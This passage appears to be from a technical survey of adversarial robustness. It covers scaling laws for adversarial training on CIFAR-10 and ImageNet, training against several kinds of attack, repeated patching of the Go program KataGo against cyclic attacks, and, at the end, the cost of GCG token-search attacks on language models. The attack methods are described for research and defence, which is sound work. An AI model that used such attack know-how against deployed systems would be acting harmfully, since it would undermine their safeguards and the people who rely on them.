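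The mixtures form because gradient descent moves each unit's weights in a direction that correlates with the labels, and the sum of all the useful features is such a direction. They barely affect the network's output on clean inputs, so ordinary training doesn't remove them. They raise the loss on attack examples, so adversarial training removes them, with only a small change to the weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training leaves a two-layer network with a clean error close to zero but an adversarial error close to 100%, even with unlimited data. Further training with a one-step attack brings the same network's adversarial error close to zero against every input change within the limit. The robust weights also minimise the clean loss, but ordinary training does not find them.

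Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, reached a similar result without relying on gradient descent. In a restricted family of two-layer networks, many choices of weights bring the clean loss close to its minimum. In those that also minimise the adversarial loss, almost every unit responds to only one feature.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the idea on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while its clean accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%. Most units' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before adversarial training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more. This fits the theory, but adversarial training started from those earlier weights, so some similarity was likely anyway.

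Capacity still matters in this account. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot be robust on the same data, because they cannot filter out weak signals. A unit that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold can filter them out, much like the rounding in Nakkiran's first task. Once a network has enough of these units, its size is no longer what keeps it from being robust.

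That may be true of part of the problem on real images, since adversarial training does make an ordinary network far more robust without enlarging it. But the theory predicts almost no adversarial error on new data, and the purified ResNet-34 still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

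## What more data and more compute add

A wide network can learn to classify nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack and still get about half of the attacked test images wrong. A shortage of training data would explain that gap. Researchers have been testing this explanation since 2018, first by adding more photographs and then by adding artificial images. Most of the rise in robust accuracy since then has come from this work.

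### Why robustness can take more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task in which each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs from one class are centred on θ and those from the other on −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every number. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier.

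Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A classifier trained on a single example is then more than 99.9% accurate on clean inputs, even though its weights are mostly noise. Each weight is the correct ±1 plus a random error of about 5. On a clean input these errors largely cancel, and the score averages about 10,000 in the right direction. An attacker who can change every number in the input by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 20,000. Robust accuracy is close to zero because the errors add up in that sum instead of cancelling.

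Averaging ten examples reduces the typical error in each weight to about 1.6. The average score stays at 10,000, but the attack now removes only about 7,500 from it, and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general. When σ grows no faster than d^(1/4), one example is enough for high clean accuracy. High robust accuracy takes at most about ε²√d examples, ignoring constants. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, any learner gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong. At a fixed ε, multiplying the number of dimensions by 100 therefore multiplies the number of examples needed for robustness by about ten, while clean accuracy still needs only one.

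The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, so neither a larger network nor more computation can overcome it. In this task, unlike those of Tsipras and colleagues and of Nakkiran, a linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. A linear classifier with weights θ would have almost perfect accuracy under attack, but the learner has not seen enough examples to find it.

How much extra data robustness requires also depends on how the data is distributed. In a second task, whose inputs consist of +1s and −1s like those in Nakkiran's first, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number needs no more than it does for clean accuracy. This may be why adversarial training on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly binary, carries over so well to new digits. Rounding offers no such help on SVHN. When Schmidt and colleagues trained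 on SVHN subsets of different sizes, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did.

### Photographs without labels

Labelling photographs by hand is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian task the extra examples do not need labels. The learner trains an ordinary classifier, which can be mediocre, on a few labelled examples. It then uses that classifier to guess labels for many unlabelled inputs, and averages the inputs using the guessed labels.

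Wrong guesses do little harm. If two thirds of the guesses are right, the wrong third cancels half of the right ones, and the average still points roughly towards θ, at about a third of its length. The shorter length doesn't change the classifier's answers, and the noise keeps shrinking as examples accumulate. Irrelevant inputs do more harm. If half of the unlabelled inputs belong to neither class, the learner needs about twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many in total.

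Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They used an ordinary classifier to predict labels for the new images, then trained a network on the combined data with the TRADES loss. Its robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, and its clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9%. The robust accuracy figures come from PGD and a similar gradient-based attack, so AutoAttack would probably lower them somewhat.

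Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset raised clean accuracy to 96.4%, but robust accuracy was zero. Extra data therefore helps adversarial training but does not replace it.

In an experiment on SVHN, nearly all of the benefit of extra data came from the images rather than their labels. The dataset comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. Replacing those labels with guesses still gave gains of 4 to 10 points over training without the extra images, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

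### Images from generative models

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, and many tasks have no such collection. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) therefore generated the extra images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, used the model to produce a million new images and the classifier to label them, and ran adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

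It's not obvious why this should work, because the generative model was trained only on images the classifier already had. The model can fill in the space between those images, using the assumptions about how images vary that are built into its design, but it can't supply new facts about the world.

Gowal and colleagues argue that extra images are useful only if they are varied and don't simply duplicate the training set. They checked this by finding each extra image's nearest neighbour in a pool of training, test and generated images. For mixup's blended images, 90% of the nearest neighbours were training images and 4% were test images. For images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, training and test images each made up 29% of the nearest neighbours.

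Even blurry images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class raised robust accuracy slightly, from 54.4% to 55.4% on a 28-layer wide ResNet. Images from StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator, raised it to 58.2%, and images from the diffusion model raised it to 60.7%. Generated images also helped when the classifier that labelled them was only 74% accurate. The largest network then reached 59.8%, compared with 57.1% for the same design without generated images.

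With 100 million generated images and much longer training, that network reached 66.1% robust accuracy, more than any earlier network trained on extra photographs. The method helped far less on ImageNet, where five million generated images raised robust accuracy only from 44.4% to 45.3%. Generated images may add less variety there because ImageNet already has 1.28 million varied training images. Another possible reason is that training was much shorter than in the best CIFAR-10 run.

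### Better images and longer training

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same procedure but used a newer diffusion model. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Running the generator for 20 steps instead of 5 lowered FID from 35.5 to 1.8 and raised robust accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%.

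They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the number of training updates the same, which separates the effect of data from that of compute. These are the AutoAttack results for a 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, after training on the equivalent of 400 passes through the original dataset:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best version | Robust accuracy, last version |
|---|---|---|
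| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting fades as the data grow and disappears with 500,000 generated images. This strongly supports the view that networks overfit because they see the same images too often. Rice and colleagues had also found that extra photographs helped, but their results were too noisy to show the effect this clearly.

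Beyond 500,000 images the gains are small, and going from one million to 50 million adds barely a percentage point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited ability to use so many images. Training time was another limit. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, the network's performance had already peaked by epoch 90. The old advice to stop training early therefore applies to small datasets, while training longer is better when there is enough data.

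Their best network, which had 70 layers, was trained on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs and reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. Without generated images, the same design reached 57.14% robust accuracy and 85.29% clean accuracy. Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, and the extra data also recovers much of that loss.

### Data and compute in certified networks

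Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a similar pattern without adversarial training. They built networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, so they could prove when no permitted change to an image would alter the network's answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images with a correct answer and such a proof. They limited perturbations to 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm, less than a third of the usual 0.5.

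Networks were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that total compute stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy. Adding compute to a fixed dataset helped much less, and the gains flattened out. The networks were large enough to fit the training images robustly, so capacity did not limit their accuracy.

The paper also suggests why robustness needs more data. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 strongest components left 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly from what remained, but an attacker can easily overwrite signals that weak. When they restored the 16 strongest components, an ordinary network reached 86% and a certified one only 35%. A robust classifier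 has to do without many faint signals that generalise well, so it needs more examples to learn from the rest.

In the worst case, robust training needs an impractical amount of data. Prach and Lampert constructed a task like Nakkiran's second one, where a robust classifier has to learn an arbitrary rule. With 50,000 training examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%. The rule then has about 4.2 million possible inputs, and the training set covers only about 1% of them. Natural images are clearly easier than this, since doubling the data helped so reliably.

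### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger network and more images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out how to do this for CIFAR-10 from more than 200 training runs. They trained eight wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on images from seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The datasets held between 5 and 100 million generated images, and each network saw nearly every image only once. All runs used the TRADES loss and ten-step PGD, so each update took about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

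They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to limited model size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. A is 6.69. For perfect generated images, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. For imperfect ones, E is multiplied by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^(−0.28), so poorer images increase the loss that remains and make adding more images less useful. The formula also predicted the results for two generator settings that were not used to fit it.

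For the largest network, with 316 million parameters, trained on 100 million images from the best generator, the size term is 0.06, the data term 0.11 and the floor 0.56, for a total loss of 0.73. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their runs, which gives about 71% here. Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger would take about 100 times the compute, lower the loss to 0.66 and raise robust accuracy to about 76%. Because the exponents are small, the network or the dataset must grow about 20-fold to halve its term.

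Because the two exponents are almost equal, the best use of extra compute is to increase network size and data at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, the optimum under the formula is a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. Researchers had found a similar balance in ordinary language-model training. In adversarial training, the balance depends on good images. Under a simpler fit for the worst generator setting, most of the extra compute went to enlarging the network, since more bad images were of little use.

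By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same total compute but more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point above the old record, and takes less than a third of the compute to run. Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct. Its robust accuracy was 73.71% and its clean accuracy was 93.68%.

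### The predicted plateau

With unlimited network size and unlimited perfect images, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues place human performance at roughly the same level. They estimate that getting close to it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is up to a billion times the compute of their best run.

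The last few points require most of that compute. At 10^25 operations, the formula gives a loss of 0.53 with perfect images, or about 86% robust accuracy. With images as good as those from one of the best generators in the study, it gives 0.61, or about 80%. Ten thousand times more compute would therefore improve robustness substantially, but nobody is likely to use that much to sort small photographs into ten classes.

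The 90% plateau is uncertain. It assumes perfect generated images, and for the best generator tested, the loss floor is 0.56, or about 84% accuracy. A second formula, which fits poor generators better, puts the floor for perfect images at 0.52, or about 87%. Converting loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation here, because no network came close to such low losses. The law also describes only one family of networks and one training method. A better method could lower the floor, as better generators did.

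### Attacked images that no longer show their label

If the formula is right that error has a floor, something other than network size and data must be causing the remaining errors. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attacked images themselves were the cause. A perturbation limit of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change what an image shows. Attacks on ordinary networks add what looks like faint noise, but attacks on a very robust network can change edges and textures in ways that people notice too.

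AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified all of these attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The people later classified the unaltered versions too. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. The other 727 counted as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for example by classifying an altered image of a horse as a dog.

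If the people classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the formula's plateau. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The study is small, and all three participants were members of the research team. They received little training for the task, and they were assumed to classify 7,371 of the images correctly without being tested on them. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the other 2,629 images when these were unaltered, so part of the human error comes from photographs that are hard to recognise even without an attack. The close match between 90.46% and the plateau may be partly luck, because the plateau depends heavily on the choice of formula.

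Removing invalid images from the benchmark also favors the network more than it appears to. AutoAttack stops at the first change that fools the network. If that change hides the horse, another permitted change might still fool the network while leaving the horse clearly visible. To show that an image is an unfair test, a researcher would have to search for such a change and fail to find one.

Still, the examples show that some attacks within the usual limit change what people see. This weakens the assumption that permitted changes never affect the correct label, so 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 may be the wrong target. Such attacks could also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that ten-step PGD can turn an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network is then trained to label as a horse with near certainty. Dong and colleagues had blamed such overconfident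 labels for robust overfitting.

### Adversarial training on a billion photographs

Researchers have to generate most of the data for CIFAR-10 experiments, but the web has plenty of photographs at ImageNet's resolution. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), by a separate group (Wang, Li and colleagues), introduced a method called AdvXL and used it to run adversarial training on up to 1.3 billion web images. These images come with captions instead of class labels, so the group trained the image network to match its output for each attacked image to a fixed text network's output for the caption.

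To keep the compute manageable, training started with small versions of the images and a one-step attack, then switched briefly to full-size images and a three-step attack. For a mid-sized network on ImageNet, the second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

The networks below are vision transformers of increasing size (B, L and H). Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD at 4/255, and the third column gives the number of images processed in the first stage, including repeats.

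| Network | Training data | Images processed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | ImageNet (1.28 million) | 256 million | 52.5% |
| L | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.7% |
| H | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.9% |
| L | plus ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 56.1% |
| L | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| H | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| L | plus LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
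| H | plus DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Moving from the L network to the larger H network added only 0.2 points when training used ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with the larger dataset and longer training. This fits the CIFAR-10 finding that network size and data should grow together. More varied data also helped when the amount of training stayed the same, adding 1.4 points for the L network. The largest gains are harder to attribute to any one factor, because network size, data and training length all increased at once.

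The largest AdvXL network has about a billion parameters and reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model. It used about 12 times as much compute as that model but, by the two groups' own counts, less than the best CIFAR-10 network of the same year. It is five times the size of the largest models Reznik and colleagues compared, but only a tenth of the smallest size Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests for a robust ImageNet model. The improvement is in the direction their law predicts, but it is weak evidence for the law because the training data grew along with the model.

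Large datasets do much less for robustness when the training is not adversarial. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate, which is the share of images a model classifies correctly before an attack but wrongly after it, fell by about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so neither figure isolates one cause.

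Despite the title, these results have little bearing on adversarial examples in the usual sense. Most of the changes were coloured masks, blur, noise and shifts in artistic style, none of them optimised against the model being tested. A model can perform well on all of these and still fail completely under PGD.

### The best scores in 2026

Bunzel lists 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, only 1.6 points above the 2024 result of Bartoldson and colleagues. Switching to generated images added nine points in 2021, and better generators and longer training added another four and a half by 2023. Progress has slowed, as expected from the scaling law, and most of the gap to 90% remains.

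On ImageNet, AdvXL's 71.0% at 4/255 is the highest published figure identified up to late 2026. Few groups have tried to match its scale. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel examined, 29 used no extra training data. So extra data alone can probably still improve results more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where researchers have already used hundreds of millions of images.

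## Whether training on one kind of attack protects against others

More data and larger networks improve robustness against the kind of attack used in training. But an attacker could make larger changes than those used in training, spread them differently across the pixels, or rotate the image instead of adding noise to it.

### Larger limits and the ℓ2 norm

Mądry and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone, with limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and then tested the networks with PGD at other limits and in the ℓ2 norm. Both networks did at least as well below the trained limit as at it, because a smaller limit gives the attacker fewer options. On MNIST, robust accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. According to *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018), the network breaks down above 0.4.

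The drop doesn't have to come that early. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 can turn every image a uniform grey, but below that limit, rounding each pixel to black or white still recovers the digits. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the network had instead learned first-layer filters that ignore any pixel darker than about 0.3, just enough to block the training attack. An attacker with a slightly higher limit can push all the background pixels over that threshold at once, which probably explains the sudden drop.

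In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the ℓ2 changes needed to fool Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network were as small as those needed to fool an undefended one. Mądry and colleagues had reported fairly good accuracy even at an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse people, but PGD had missed many successful attacks. Schott, Rauber and colleagues added attacks that need only the network's answers, not its gradients.

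Tramèr and Boneh measured the difference on their own ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, at an ℓ2 limit of 2. Its robust accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. When they used the most effective of their ℓ2 attacks on each image, robust accuracy was 11.3%, only slightly above the 8.5% of an ordinary network.

The threshold filters also explain this. A background pixel below the threshold has almost no effect on the output, so PGD can't use the gradient to find which pixels to brighten. Yet an ℓ2 limit of 2 allows an attack to brighten 16 pixels by 0.5 each, which takes all of them over the threshold. Restarting PGD many times only partly fixes the problem. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), PGD with 10,000 random starts still overstated ℓ2 robustness on MNIST by an average of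 10 percentage points compared with the best attack, and by 50 points in the worst case.

Robustness carries over between norms much better on CIFAR-10, where thresholds are less useful. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained one network on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 and another on ℓ2 attacks at 0.5. Under ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network had a robust accuracy of 59.4%, compared with 70.0% for the ℓ2-trained network. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ2-trained network reached 29.4%, compared with 51.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

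Neither network was robust to attacks that bend the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. Under one such attack, StAdv, robust accuracy was 6.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 0.8% for the ℓ2-trained one. MNIST networks have a similar weakness. Tramèr and colleagues got Mądry and colleagues' network to misclassify a digit by rotating it 20° before running an ordinary ℓ∞ attack.

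### Training on several kinds at once

The obvious remedy is to include every kind of attack in training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. Both make one attack example of each kind for every training image:

- The "max" method trains only on the example with the highest loss.
- The "avg" method trains on all the examples and averages their losses.

Both need about twice as much attack computation for two kinds of attack, and three times as much for three. The table compares networks trained on one kind of attack with networks trained on several. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the pixel changes, so an ℓ1 limit favours large changes to a few pixels. All figures are robust accuracies on 1,000 test images.

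| Dataset and test attack | Trained on that kind alone | "Max" training | "Avg" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 91.1% | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 10 | 78.5% | 62.6% | 53.9% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 2 | 71.8% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| MNIST, worst of the three | – | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 71.0% | 65.7% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 2000/255 | 66.2% | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the two | – | 61.1% | 59.4% |

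Training on several kinds of attack protects against them better than training on only one. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network classified only 16.4% of images correctly under the worse of the two attacks, against 61.1% for "max" training. But the combined networks were less robust to each kind of attack than networks trained on that kind alone, by about 4 to 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 to 25 on MNIST.

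The much larger drop in accuracy on MNIST comes partly from gradient masking. The combined networks learned threshold filters to resist the ℓ∞ attacks, and these filters hid the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks needed. On CIFAR-10 the combined networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so they had enough capacity, and the drop came from generalising less well to new images. More training data might therefore reduce it, although Tramèr and Boneh did not test this.

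Resisting each attack separately is also not enough if an attacker can mix them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with weaker ℓ∞ noise, keeping the total budget fixed, the robust accuracy of "max" training fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only three points. This agrees with their proof that, for a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of noise is no stronger than choosing the better one for each image.

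### Do some kinds of attack conflict?

Tramèr and Boneh argued that part of the trade-off may be unavoidable. They used the constructed task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature of +1 or −1 and many weak ones. In the earlier example, there were 10,000 weak features that averaged 0.03 in the direction of the label.

As before, an ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but barely change the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can change the sum of the weak features, which averages 300, by only 2. So a classifier that uses the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that uses the weak features resists the ℓ1 attacker.

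No classifier can resist both attacks. If the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak features point to −1. If the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input labelled −1, the result looks exactly the same, so any answer that is right for one input is wrong for the other. If the two labels are equally common, the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%, so they average 50%, the same as random guessing. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

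The proof shows that a conflict is possible, but it is weak evidence of one in photographs because, as in the original task, the ℓ∞ attack changes the correct answer.

An observation by Tramèr and Boneh suggests that some of the robustness lost when training on several attacks is lost because training misses a better solution. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A simple program could check for them, send those images to a network trained on rotations and send the rest to one trained on ℓ∞ noise. This combined system would have an average robust accuracy of about 77% over the two attacks, but "avg" training reached only 73.0%.

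### Unforeseen attacks

A trainer can only include attacks that somebody has already thought of. To test whether adversarial training could help protect against unforeseen attacks, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the network's scores for a clean image and for its attacked version, much like the second term in TRADES. They proved that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far those attacks move its scores. But a trainer can measure and reduce this movement only for the known attack, so the proof doesn't guarantee protection against an unknown one.

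They also tried a cheaper penalty based on random noise. These are the results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks and tested on 12 kinds, including simulated snow, colour shifts and kaleidoscope patterns:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | Average of 12 attacks | Worst of 12 for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.5% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| PGD with a penalty on attacked scores | 83.2% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
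| PGD with a penalty on scores under random noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

Using random noise in addition to attack examples helps here, mostly against StAdv and colour shifts, although noise was useless as a replacement for them in 2014. It also lowers robustness to the attack used in training by ten points. Even the best figure in the last column is below the 10% that random guessing would score on ten classes.

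*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2023 benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks that also found worst-case performance below random guessing, so the problem is not limited to these networks. A model can have respectable average accuracy across attacks and still offer little protection against an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image.

### Adding new attacks as they appear

If nobody can anticipate every attack, a developer could instead update the network whenever a new one appears. Dai and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs, then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ attacks and colour shifts in turn, with ten more epochs for each. When those epochs used only the newest attack, the network forgot much of what it had learned:

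| After training on | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Colour shifts | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| then StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| then ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| then colour shifts | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Training on one attack strengthens the defence against related attacks, as the recovery under ℓ2 in the third row shows, but it erases what the network learned earlier about resisting unrelated ones. By the end, the network had almost no defence left against StAdv.

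Replaying old attacks prevents most of the forgetting. Dai and colleagues adapted a 2022 method that picks one known attack for each batch, favouring those on which the network does worst. This raised the final worst-case figure from 2.5% to 29.4%, and adding the penalty on attacked scores raised it to 34.9%. "Max" training from scratch on all four attacks did slightly better, at 37.4%, but took 61 hours. The updated network took 27 hours in total, with each update taking about three. Training from scratch also gave better results on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so updating mainly saves time.

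### Patching a Go program

Dai and colleagues drew their attacks from a fixed list. An attacker who studies the patched system to find attacks that still work is harder to stop. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied such attackers in Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them.

The target was KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) had introduced a "cyclic" attack on it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the whole ring without KataGo detecting the danger. The attacker is a small network trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it can query but whose weights it has no access to. It otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it won 97% of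 its games against KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from cyclic positions. The table shows what happened when KataGo could examine 4,096 positions per move, well above what it needs for superhuman play:

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patch | original cyclic attacker | 97% |
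| May 2023 | cyclic attacker retrained on this version | 47% |
| December 2023 | cyclic attacker retrained again | 65% |
| May 2024, with that attacker's positions added | same attacker as in December | 3% |
| May 2024 | new cyclic attacker | 75% |

The patch against the December attacker worked almost perfectly, but a new attacker then won three quarters of its games with a larger ring. Training the new attacker, including the earlier attackers it was built on, took 9% of the compute used to train that version of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December version with a smaller search, but none of 200 games after a patch.

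Cyclic positions made up only a tiny part of KataGo's practice, so Tseng and colleagues ran a more intensive version themselves. They started from the unpatched 2022 program and repeated these steps nine times:

1. Freeze the latest attacker and continue training KataGo, with 18% of games against that attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Stop when KataGo's win rate against the attacker levels off.
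3. Freeze the new KataGo and continue training the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen search size or uses up its compute budget.

In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on when KataGo could examine 256 positions per move. It generally kept its defences against earlier attackers, probably because their games stayed in the training data. But the ninth attacker, trained against the final version of KataGo, won 59% of games when KataGo could examine 4,096 positions per move and still won 42% when it could examine 65,536.

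Two other attackers, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% when it searched 4,096. Repeated training therefore made successful attacks harder to find, at least when KataGo searched more positions. It also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the final version lost 66% of its games to the unpatched program.

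All nine attackers used the cyclic attack, as did the two new ones. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences are minor to a person, because anyone who knows how to stop one version can stop the others by capturing the inner group in time. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular shapes without learning the general danger. KataGo's type of network is not the cause, because Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go, and a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games.

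Training against one attack at a time therefore failed to protect KataGo from even a single family of attacks, although Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. More rounds might succeed, since several attackers in the middle of the nine rounds were trained with too little compute and remained weak. Over those rounds, training the defence took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues suggest that finding new attacks with less compute would let KataGo train against many more of them, which it may need to learn the general rule.

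## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train language models on attacks using the same basic loop as for image models, but attacks on text take far more computation, and it is harder to define a small change or a correct response. Attackers can also type whatever they like into a language model, whereas a Go program limits them to legal moves.

### What changes when the input is text

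A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000. PGD can move a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but a token has no in-between values, so an attacker can only replace it or leave it alone. The attacker can still use the gradient to pick out replacements that might raise the loss. But the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the attacker has to run the model on many candidates to find ones that work.

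With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token sequences. A widely used attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues estimate in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that one such step takes as much computation as 131 forward passes through the model. A PGD step takes as much as about three, because a backward pass requires roughly twice the computation of a forward one. A 64-step GCG attack on a single text therefore takes as much computation as about 8,400 forward passes, some 400 times as much as seven-step PGD.

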